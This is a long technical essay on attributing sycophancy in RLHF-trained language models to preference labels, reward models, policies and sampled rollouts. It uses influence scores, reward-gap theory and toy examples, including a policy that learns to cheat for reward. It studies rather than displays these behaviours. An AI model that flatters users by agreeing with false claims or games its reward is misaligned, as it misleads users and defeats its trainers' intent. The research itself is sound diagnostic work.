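To avoid inverting the Hessian, they use a method called DataInf. If $v_i$ is the loss gradient of training pair $i$, we can approximate the damped Hessian by the average of the matrices $v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I$. Inverting that average is still too expensive, but each matrix on its own has a simple inverse. DataInf inverts them separately and averages the results:

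$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(I-\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda+v_i^\top v_i}\right)$$

DataInf averages inverses instead of inverting the average, and the two results differ. With one parameter, $\lambda=1$ and gradients of 1 and 3, inverting the average gives 1/6, or about 0.17, while DataInf gives 0.30. The worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. The exact calculation is infeasible on an 8-billion-parameter model, so Min and colleagues could not measure the actual error and instead judged DataInf by whether it found bad labels.

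DataInf needs only dot products between gradients, so the gradients can be compressed. The reward model trains about 42 million added parameters and leaves the rest of the network frozen, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Even so, the gradients of 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes. The compression step shuffles the entries of each gradient, multiplies every entry by a random +1 or −1, and adds up the entries within each of 65,536 equal bins. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the unwanted cross terms have random signs and cancel on average. Compression reduces the 100,000 gradients to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing them took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores took 92 seconds. An investigator who is unsure of the target can try another validation set by computing new gradients only for the validation pairs.

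### How well the scores find sycophantic labels

To test the scores, Min and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. They sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate every response for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Where the labeler had chosen the less sycophantic response and the average ratings differed by less than 1.5 points, the researchers swapped the label, which changed 4.17 per cent of the labels, or about 625. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the altered data and scored the training pairs against 171 validation pairs.

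The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.711, so a randomly chosen flipped pair had a 71 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Four simpler detectors, based on the reward model's confidence or on distances between activations, reached at most 0.585. A similar experiment with labels flipped to favor longer responses gave an AUC of 0.800.

An AUC of 0.711 is less useful than it sounds because flipped labels are rare. To catch 80 per cent of them, the sycophancy detector also has to flag 51.1 per cent of the about 14,375 unflipped pairs, or about 7,350. The table gives the same calculation for both experiments.

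| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels among 15,000 | 984 | 625 |
| Flipped labels caught at 80% recall | 787 | 500 |
| Unflipped pairs flagged as well | about 4,700 | about 7,300 |
| Share of flagged pairs with a flipped label | 14% | 6% |

For sycophancy, the investigator would have to read more than half the dataset to find 500 flipped labels. Reading the same number of pairs at random would find about 330. The ranking is more useful near the top, since its average precision over all thresholds was 0.121, almost three times that of a random ranking. The scores can therefore produce a short list of pairs worth reading, but deleting every pair above a threshold would remove mostly unaltered data.

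Some of the 7,300 false alarms may be correct detections, because the original human labels also contain errors. Min and colleagues checked this by scoring the dataset with its original labels and giving 100 top-scoring pairs to human annotators, who did not know which response the first labeler had chosen. The annotators disagreed with 55 of the labels, compared with 33 in a random sample of 100. For length, the figures were 47 and 13. But the annotators were choosing the more helpful and honest response, so they may have disagreed with a label for reasons other than sycophancy.

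The validation set also determines what kind of sycophancy the scores can find. The rating scale covered flattery and bias towards the user's opinion, and its lowest score went to neutral or balanced responses. The ratings did not depend on whether the user was right, so the target is close to the plain agreement that the investigator wanted to avoid. In one of the four highest-scoring pairs, a user says thanks for the analysis of a story. The preferred response offers sympathy for the user's "unhappy experience" and suggests seeking counsel, while the rejected one just says "You're welcome!" The sympathy is misplaced, but the user has made no false claim. The ratings are also not very precise. On 100 responses, their correlation with the combined ratings of two researchers was 0.56, and the correlation between the two researchers' own ratings was 0.62.

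The source of the validation pairs also matters. In the length experiment, replacing the HH-RLHF validation pairs with pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.620. An investigator who builds a validation set from users' recent complaints and compares it with preference data collected a year earlier should expect a loss of this kind. The size of the set seems to matter less, since performance on sycophancy levelled off at about 100 pairs.

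The comparison also left out a much simpler detector. The two language models' ratings determined which labels to flip, so a search for pairs whose preferred response they rated as slightly more sycophantic would catch every flipped label, along with pairs that had this pattern from the start. GPT-4o and Gemini did serve as baselines, but only to pick the more helpful response. The advantage of influence scores would have to be that they find the pairs that changed the reward model, and testing that requires retraining.

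### Retraining the reward model

Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the altered dataset and retrained the reward model. They then measured its accuracy on the 171 validation pairs and on a set of 150 pairs in which the labeler preferred the more sycophantic response.

| Training data | Accuracy, less sycophantic choice | Accuracy, more sycophantic choice |
|---|---|---|
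| With planted labels | 55.56% | 74.00% |
| Top 2.09% of labels reversed | 61.99% | 73.33% |
| Top 4.17% reversed | 61.99% | 69.33% |
| Top 6.26% reversed | 71.93% | 68.00% |
| Original labels, nothing planted | 62.57% | 74.00% |

In the first column, the last reversal beats the original data by more than nine points. Min and colleagues suggest that it also corrected biased labels that were in HH-RLHF from the start. That may be so, but the result is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the labels were reversed for hurting performance on the same 171 pairs used to measure the gain. With an average precision of 0.121, most of the reversed labels were probably original human judgments. Min and colleagues also did not compare the result with reversing the same number of labels at random.

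The second column suggests that the reward model may simply have started penalizing agreement more. As accuracy rose on pairs where the labeler chose the less sycophantic response, it fell on pairs where the labeler chose the more sycophantic one. The largest reversal gained 28 pairs in the first set and lost 9 in the second.

Holding some pairs back would avoid the circularity. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applies influence scores to a reward model for summaries. It computes the scores from 100 validation pairs and holds out the rest for testing.

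*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports a more thorough retraining experiment, though on a bias towards long and heavily formatted responses. The researchers sampled many slightly perturbed versions of a trained reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, and measured how the loss on each training pair covaried with the loss on a benchmark. This covariance is closely related to the influence score. They used it to calculate a new weight for each of 74,508 pairs, then retrained with five seeds. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2) on benchmark items where the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell by 14.0 points on items where the better response was.

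The benchmark supplied both the target and the main test, so some circularity remains. But the effect is much larger than the noise across seeds, and the scores helped explain a side effect. The retrained model did much worse at preferring a full answer to a refusal when the prompt deserved an answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed the diagnosis. Those pairs favored the longer response for a good reason, and the new weights had weakened what the model learned from them along with the bias.

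Neither group trained a policy. Min and colleagues measured only how a reward model ranks existing responses, so their experiment does not show whether reversing the labels would make a chatbot trained against that reward model less sycophantic.

### Letting the reward model stand in for the policy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tried to link preference pairs to the behavior of a trained policy. They fine-tuned four language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with either PPO or DPO. In one test, they asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about demographic groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the rise, since training on helpfulness data may have made the models more inclined to agree with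 whatever a user says.

They then used DataInf to look for the responsible data. With DPO, they could score preference pairs on the policy because the pairs appear in the DPO loss. The pairs don't appear in the PPO loss, so they computed the scores on the reward model instead. For each test prompt, they took one response from before the PPO stage and one from after it, and treated the two as a preference pair. A training pair's score estimates how much it affected the reward model's ranking of these two responses. They reasoned that PPO changes the policy by maximising reward, so whatever shaped the reward should also have shaped the change.

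This is a reasonable first approximation, and they used the reward model that had guided their PPO runs. But it assumes that a pair's effect on the policy is proportional to its effect on the reward. One pair might raise the reward for a kind of response that the policy almost never produces, which leaves PPO little to reinforce. Another might raise the reward only slightly, but on prompts that come up constantly during training, and so have a much larger effect on the policy. The score doesn't depend on which prompts PPO used, how strong the KL penalty was, or how long training ran.

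The substitution also assumes that the behavior came from the PPO stage. For agreement with stereotypes, most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before the reward model was used. Preference pairs flagged as suspicious using the reward model would therefore explain at most the smaller part of that increase.

The influence formula needs a loss that is convex in the network's parameters. Li and colleagues defend the mathematics by noting that their loss functions are convex, but the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, not in the parameters of the neural network that produces them. They also had to approximate their fully fine-tuned models with low-rank versions before applying DataInf. To check the results, they picked out training examples that looked harmful and compared the scores with human intuition, but they did not remove any data and retrain.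 The scores may still be informative about the reward model, but the experiment does not test the step from reward model to policy.

### Reading the labels directly

An investigator can also skip the gradients and count what the labelers preferred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this early on with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the labeler's choice:

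$$p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's learned weight. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature shifted the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the labelers also favored truthful responses.

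Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic had trained partly on this data and then used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive responses endorsing each misconception with responses correcting it. The preference model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, though a bare correction is also short and unhelpful. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Training Claude 2 against this preference model increased some, but not all, forms of sycophancy.

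The regression treats a match with the user's beliefs as one feature, whether or not those beliefs are true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two cases by applying their validity-aware grader to three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from people comparing chatbots on a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

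| Gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

The bottom row replaces agreeableness with the grader's flag for inappropriate agreement, and most of the gap disappears. Labelers preferred agreement, but mostly where a good assistant should agree. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a valid claim. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its largest listed gap is on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Its voters were the users themselves, so some were presumably judging responses to their own side of a dispute.

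These figures make it less likely that the investigator will find many plainly sycophantic labels, but the preference data could still have contributed to the sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

### How sound labels can teach a broader habit

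A small invented example with 100 preference pairs shows how this can happen. Each pair has one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 80 pairs the user's claim is true, and labelers prefer the agreeing response in 56 of them. In the other 20 the claim is false, and labelers prefer the agreeing response in only 8. These labelers are fairly sensible, since they favor agreement with true claims and correction of false ones.

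Now train a crude reward model that can detect agreement but cannot tell whether a claim is true. It has one parameter, the reward gap $g$, which is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for disagreeing. Agreement wins in 64 pairs out of 100, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at

$$g = \log\frac{64}{36} \approx 0.58$$

The reward model applies this bonus to every prompt, including those with false claims, where the labelers preferred correction by 12 to 8.

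Influence scores are little help here. Removing any one of the 64 pairs that favor agreement would lower $g$ by an estimated 0.016 or so, whether the claim was true or false. The 8 sycophantic labels and the 56 sound ones are identical to the reward model. Deleting all 8 sycophantic labels leaves 56 pairs against 36 and a gap of 0.44, so agreement with false claims still earns a bonus.

A real reward model can recognise many false claims, so it should do better than this one. It is uncertain how much better, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but did not train a reward model on them. The closest evidence concerns length, another easily detected feature that often goes with quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which labelers chose the longer response in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across several public datasets, and reward models trained on such data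 turned this mild tendency into a strong correlation between length and reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which compares the preferences of reward models with those of people, also concludes that standard training pipelines magnify subtle patterns in the data.

If agreement works the same way, the pairs responsible for sycophancy include many that an investigator would want to keep. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of the data by type of claim and reweighting it before training. In the toy model, giving more weight to the false claims shrinks the bonus by the same amount for true and false claims. Reweighting can affect the two differently only if the reward model can distinguish them.

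## Dividing blame between preference data, reward model and policy

The crude reward model fitted to 100 preference pairs adds about 0.58 to the reward for agreeing with a claim, whether the claim is true or false. This bonus might make a policy sycophantic or barely change it, depending on how often the policy agreed before training, how strongly training optimizes for reward, and which replies the policy happens to sample.

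*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* provides much of the missing step from reward model to policy, for an idealised version of training. In it, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive how much a given reward changes the rate of agreement and trace that reward back to the labelers' preferences.

### How a reward becomes behavior

Suppose training could maximise the KL-penalised reward, with the base policy as the reference, by choosing the distribution over replies freely for each prompt, with no neural network in the way. The best distribution then has a closed form:

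$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,r(x,y)},\qquad b=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Each reply keeps its base probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z_x$, the average weight under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number $b$ measures optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues call it $\beta$, but that letter already stands for the strength of the KL penalty, which is its reciprocal.)

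Take a prompt with a false claim, and let $A$ again be 1 for agreeing replies and 0 for the rest. The average of $A$ under the optimum is the base policy's average of $A\,e^{br}$ divided by $Z_x$. Subtracting the base policy's own rate of agreement leaves a covariance, which is the paper's first theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A]=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\;e^{b\,r}\big)$$

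So agreement rises exactly when the agreeing replies among those the base policy writes tend to carry larger weights. Because $A$ takes only two values, the covariance comes down to comparing two averages. Let $p$ be the rate of agreement before training and $q$ the rate after it. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the base policy's agreeing replies and $m_0$ that of all its other replies, which for simplicity all count as corrections. Then

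$$q-p=\frac{p(1-p)}{Z_x}\,(m_1-m_0),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Under weak optimization pressure $b$, the policy's rate of agreement $p$ rises by roughly $b\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the policy agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. A biased reward therefore increases agreement very little if the base policy sticks to the facts whatever the user believes.

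For a worked case, suppose that all agreeing replies to a prompt earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$ to the power of $b$ times the gap. With $b=1$:

| Agreement before training | Reward gap | Agreement after training | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 23 |
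| 50% | 0.5 | 62% | 12 |

The second and fourth rows show nearly the same rise with different causes. An investigator who sees only the rise cannot tell whether it came from a large gap and a policy that seldom agreed, or from a gap half that size and a policy that agreed half the time.

The ideal optimum is far from a real training run, so the same dependence may not appear in practice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the speed of training instead of its end point. It proves that learning is slow when the reward varies little across the replies a policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every pair of replies correctly. In the worked case, this variance is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap, so the same factor appears again. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained against a handful of reward models, the increase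 in reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.98 with the initial reward variance and −0.76 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies. In another experiment, with several policies and four public reward models, the most effective reward model differed from policy to policy. A claim such as "this reward model causes sycophancy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy that was trained.

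*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea for forecasting. It applies the replicator equation from population genetics, which describes how a type spreads according to how common it is and how much fitter it is than the rest. With one learning constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 post-training runs, and the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The report then describes attempts to suppress habits that included template-heavy answers and needless markdown. Sycophancy may follow the same pattern, but these results do not establish that.

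The size of the gap may matter less in GRPO than the table suggests, because in the worked case the advantages are the same for a gap of 0.5 as for a gap of 1. The size then matters only through the KL penalty, if the developer uses one.

### How much of the rise belongs to the reward

Suppose a developer replaces a training pipeline. In the old one, the base policy agreed with users 10 per cent of the time and the reward was the same for agreeing and disagreeing, so the final policy also agreed 10 per cent of the time. In the new one, the base policy agrees 50 per cent of the time, the reward gap in favour of agreeing is 1, and the final policy agrees 73 per cent of the time. How much of the 63-point difference is due to the change in reward?

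If we introduce the new reward before the new base policy, the reward raises agreement from 10 to 23 per cent, or 13 points. If we introduce it after the new base policy, it raises agreement from 50 to 73 per cent, or 23 points. The reward's share of the total 63-point rise is therefore 21 per cent in one order and 37 per cent in the other, and neither order is the right one. An investigator could average the two shares, but would have to say that this is a convention.

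In log-odds, the contributions add up in either order, and the reward's share is 31 per cent. This additivity depends on the constant rewards, since in general $m_1$ and $m_0$ also depend on which agreeing and correcting replies the base policy writes. Using log-odds also changes the question, because users experience a number of bad replies, not a shift in log-odds.

A less ambiguous quantity is the smallest penalty that would have prevented the rise. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting

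$$\lambda=\frac1b\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of every agreeing reply brings agreement back to the base rate. (If $m_1$ is below $m_0$, no penalty is needed.) The resulting policy is the closest one to the unpenalised optimum, in KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more than the base policy did. In the worked case $\lambda$ is simply the reward gap. It measures how far the reward is at fault for a particular base policy, and it says nothing about why that policy agreed as often as it did before training. The paper does not test the penalty in a training run, and it warns that a policy could learn to exploit the errors of whatever detector decides which replies agree.

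### Reward gaps in public reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

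On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. This share was similar for smaller and larger reward models. On most prompts, however, the corrective replies had the higher average reward, and the formula predicts that optimisation reduces sycophancy on those prompts.

They tested this prediction with best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ replies from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, a Llama 3 model with supervised fine-tuning agreed more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. A different model had written the replies used to measure the gaps, so the sign of the gap on one model's replies predicted the direction of change in another's. But best-of-$N$ involves no training, and the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the winner. To test reinforcement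 learning itself, they compared one PPO-trained checkpoint with the model it started from. The trained model was more sycophantic, as expected, but a single comparison cannot show that the reward gap was responsible.

The 30 to 40 per cent figure also needs some caution. The model was instructed to agree and never to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, which probably changes its tone and confidence as well as its verdict. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Their formula concerns replies the base policy writes without that instruction, which may be much less emphatic. A few prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, contain no false claim.

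### From labels to the reward gap

A positive gap might come from the labels or from what the reward model made of them. To separate these, Shapira and colleagues define a statistic that depends only on the labelers. Draw an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$ from the base policy, and let $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ be the probability that a labeler prefers the agreeing one. The mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds:

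$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers exactly and the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that labelers prefer the first to the second. The reward gap then equals $B$, and any excess reward for agreement comes from the labelers.

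The log-odds must be taken before averaging, because a simple count of labels can favour agreement even when $B$ is negative. Suppose four in five agreeing replies are politely supportive and beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, while the fifth is grovelling and wins only 5 per cent of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 53 per cent of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09. A perfect reward model would score agreement slightly lower than correction on average, because the labelers dislike the grovelling so strongly.

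The paper bounds how far an imperfect reward model can depart from $B$. If the true and predicted preference probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, the reward gap is within $\varepsilon/\big(\delta(1-\delta)\big)$ of $B$. With $\delta=0.1$ and an average error of 5 percentage points, the gap can differ from $B$ by up to 0.56, about as much as the bonus in the crude reward model.

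That model shows such a discrepancy. Its labelers preferred correcting false claims by 12 to 8, which gives a $B$ of −0.41, yet the reward gap is +0.58. The signs can also be reversed, as in a set of four replies that Shapira and colleagues construct, where the labelers' bias is +0.32 and the best Bradley-Terry reward model has a gap of −0.07. Measuring the labels therefore cannot replace measuring the reward.

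### The influence of one preference pair on the policy

The same formula for the optimum leads to an influence score for a single preference pair. Removing pair $d$ and retraining the reward model changes the reward of each reply by some small amount $\delta_d(x,y)$. Phase this change in gradually, with $s$ running from 0 to 1:

$$\pi_s(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,(r(x,y)+s\,\delta_d(x,y))}$$

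The logarithm of each probability changes at the rate $b\,(\delta_d-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[\delta_d])$, so a reply gains probability if its reward rises by more than the average. Multiplying by $A$, averaging over replies and setting $s=0$ gives the estimated change in agreement from removing the pair:

$$\mathcal{I}(d)\;\approx\; b\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^\star}(A,\delta_d)\;=\;b\,q(1-q)\,\big(\bar\delta_{\text{agree}}-\bar\delta_{\text{other}}\big)$$

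Here $\bar\delta_{\text{agree}}$ is the average change in reward over the trained policy's agreeing replies, and $\bar\delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change over its other replies. A pair with a negative score is suspect because removing it would reduce agreement. To score a pair across several prompts, the investigator averages its scores.

The covariance runs over replies from the trained policy, whereas the theorem about the total rise uses replies from the base policy. The influence of a pair thus depends on what the policy generates as much as on the pair itself. Suppose that removing a certain pair would lower the reward gap by 0.1 on every prompt, and return to the policies in the first table:

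| Agreement after training | Estimated change from removing the pair, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.27% | −0.03 |
| 23% | −1.8 |
| 73% | −2.0 |
| 62% | −2.4 |

The pair has the same influence on the reward model in every row, but its influence on the policy varies by a factor of almost 90.

The score is also practical to compute. The ordinary influence formula, with the reward of one reply as its target, estimates $\delta_d$. Since a covariance is linear, everything specific to the policy moves into the target gradient:

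$$\mathcal{I}(d)\;\approx\;\frac1N\,\big[\,b\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^\star}(A,\nabla_\phi r)\,\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{pref}}(d)$$

The investigator samples replies from the trained policy, labels them for agreement with the user, and computes the gradient of the reward for each. The influence calculation then uses the covariance between the labels and these gradients in place of the gradient of a loss on hand-picked validation pairs. Compressed gradients of the preference pairs, such as those used to detect biased labels, would also work with this covariance.

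This score is derived from the ideal optimum, and no experiment has tested it. It inherits the influence formula's considerable errors on the reward model and also assumes that the policy has reached the optimum, whereas real training stops earlier. The score treats each prompt separately, but a real policy shares parameters across prompts, so rewarding agreement on questions about vitamins can change its replies to questions about history. The score is probably more useful for ranking preference pairs than for predicting how far agreement would fall.

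### What a finite run happens to find

A real training run learns only from the replies it samples, whereas the optimum reweights every reply the base policy could write, however improbable. If a policy agrees with probability $p$ and training draws eight rollouts for a prompt, the probability that at least one agrees is $1-(1-p)^8$. This is 57 per cent when $p$ is 10 per cent, but 0.8 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 per cent. At the lower value, more than 99 in 100 groups of eight contain only corrections, and the reward for agreement has no effect on those updates, however large it is.

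A single agreeing rollout can have a large effect. If one rollout in a group of eight agrees and earns more than the other seven, which correct the user and receive equal rewards, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each agreeing rollout in a group split four to four. Even if only 0.1 per cent of rollouts agree, about 80 groups would include one in the first pass over 10,000 prompts. Whether the policy becomes sycophantic then depends on how readily it generalises from those 80 prompts to the other 9,920.

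Chance in the early rounds can decide the outcome. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a policy that has three actions, two of which earn the same high reward and start equally likely. With exact gradients those two would stay equally likely, but with sampled rollouts, runs from the same start diverge. Whichever action the policy samples more often early on becomes more probable, so the policy samples it even more.

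In another version, one action attempts a task honestly and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while the other cheats and always earns the reward. If cheating starts out improbable enough, a policy trained with exact gradients learns the honest solution first and moves to cheating only after many more steps. With sampled rollouts, the policy in some runs from the same starting point samples cheating early and learns it straight away. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition and does not claim that language models behave this way. But if they do, two runs with the same preference data, reward model and base policy could differ in sycophancy just because their random seeds differ.

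The initial rate of a behavior is also not enough to divide the blame. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares starting policies on problems with checkable answers. Two of them found at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on the same share of problems, 92.68 per cent, yet one scored 1.85 points higher than the other after reinforcement learning. Counting how often the base policy agrees with users is useful, but it doesn't measure how the policy will respond to updates.

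### Three places for the fault

Sycophancy after training can come from biased labels, from a reward model that generalises wrongly from fair labels, or from a policy that finds rare flattery with a very high reward. The labelers' bias $B$ and the mean reward gap help distinguish these causes. Each row below is an invented case with $b=1$ and a base policy that agrees 10 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Labelers' bias $B$ | Mean reward gap | Agreement after training |
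|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | +1.00 | +1.00 | 23% |
| Reward model that generalises wrongly | −0.41 | +0.58 | 16% |
| Rare flattery with a very high reward | −0.94 | −0.94 | 17% |

When labels are biased, the labelers prefer agreement with false claims, and an accurate reward model passes that preference on to the policy. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the preference: agreement may feel more supportive, or the labeler may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, as it should be if shared misconceptions matter much. Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, fits this conjecture because it shows a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. However, it differs in many other respects from the other datasets that Bhattacharjee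 and colleagues compared.

In the second row, the labelers favored correction, but the reward model still rewards agreement. Deleting the eight sycophantic labels from that toy dataset would lower the final rate of agreement only from 16 to 15 per cent. A perfect reward model trained on the same labels would lower it to 7 per cent.

Part of such an error may come from the language model on which the reward model was built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. It took about 100,000 pairs to narrow the difference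 substantially, and a version based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favour text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on. Neither result concerns sycophancy, but both show an effect that influence scores for preference pairs would miss, because those scores can only divide the blame among the pairs and cannot assign any to the base model.

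The evidence against reward models is weaker for sycophancy than for other biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, researchers rewrote replies to make them more flattering and asked people and models to choose between the versions. Four reward models picked the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority of people on 41 per cent of the pairs, where random choice would have disagreed on about half. The reward models seem to have matched the overall rate without learning which flattery people like. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. If a judge of this kind supplied the reward, the investigator should examine the judge before any human labels.

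The third row is the hardest to detect, because both averages look healthy. Suppose every correction earns 1, 99 in 100 agreeing replies earn 0, and the remaining one, an especially effective piece of flattery, earns 6. Agreeing replies then average 0.06, so the mean gap is −0.94. Under weak pressure ($b=0.5$), training reduces agreement from 10 to 7 per cent. But the weights grow exponentially with $b$, and at $b=1$ the rare flattery gains enough weight to raise agreement to 17 per cent. Shapira and colleagues give the reverse case, in which rare, highly rewarded corrections reverse a rise in agreement.

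Blaming the policy for this is a simplification, since a reward model scored that flattery at 6. Labelers may really love it, or the reward model may be extrapolating to a kind of reply that the preference data barely covers. Unlike in the other two cases, averaging over the base policy's replies would not reveal the problem, because this flattery makes up only one in a thousand of them. After training, it makes up 80 per cent of the agreeing replies. A preference pair whose removal would lower the flattery's reward by 0.1 has an estimated effect on agreement of −1.1 percentage points if we take the covariance over the trained policy's replies, but less than a hundredth of that if we take it over the base policy's.

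With eight rollouts per prompt, a reply this rare appears in 0.8 per cent of groups, so a short run may never sample it. If the policy never samples it and otherwise reaches the optimum, agreement falls to about 4 per cent instead of rising to 17. A run that sampled the flattery and one that didn't would have the same preference pairs, reward model and base policy, and would differ only in their rollouts.

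## Scoring rollouts when each one changes the data that follows

If two runs differ in sycophancy only because they sampled different rollouts, an investigator who kept the rollouts can try to identify which ones made the policy more sycophantic. Unlike a preference pair, a rollout contributes to the gradient of the policy's loss, but it also affects which rollouts the policy generates later.

### Replaying the old data or collecting new data

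Suppose a policy learned from a rollout $z$ in which it agreed with the user, in round 40 of a 300-round run. To find the effect of $z$, we leave it out of the round-40 update and continue training. From round 41, we can train the altered policy on the rollouts recorded in the original run or let it generate its own. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls these options replay and recollection. They give the same answer with a fixed dataset, but generally not in on-policy training.

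Let $\theta_T$ be the final parameters and $\theta_T^{-z}$ the final parameters without $z$. The two effects on a target function $f$ are

$$\Delta_{\text{replay}} = f(\theta_T^{-z}) - f(\theta_T) \quad\text{with all later rollouts as recorded}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{recollect}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T^{-z})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T)\big] \quad\text{over all the ways training could continue after round 40}$$

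Replay concerns the one run that took place. Recollection compares two distributions of runs, which is closer to what the investigator wants to know but takes much more compute to measure. In both cases $z$ is a single occurrence, so the same text in round 3 and in round 300 counts as two rollouts, because it updates a different policy each time.

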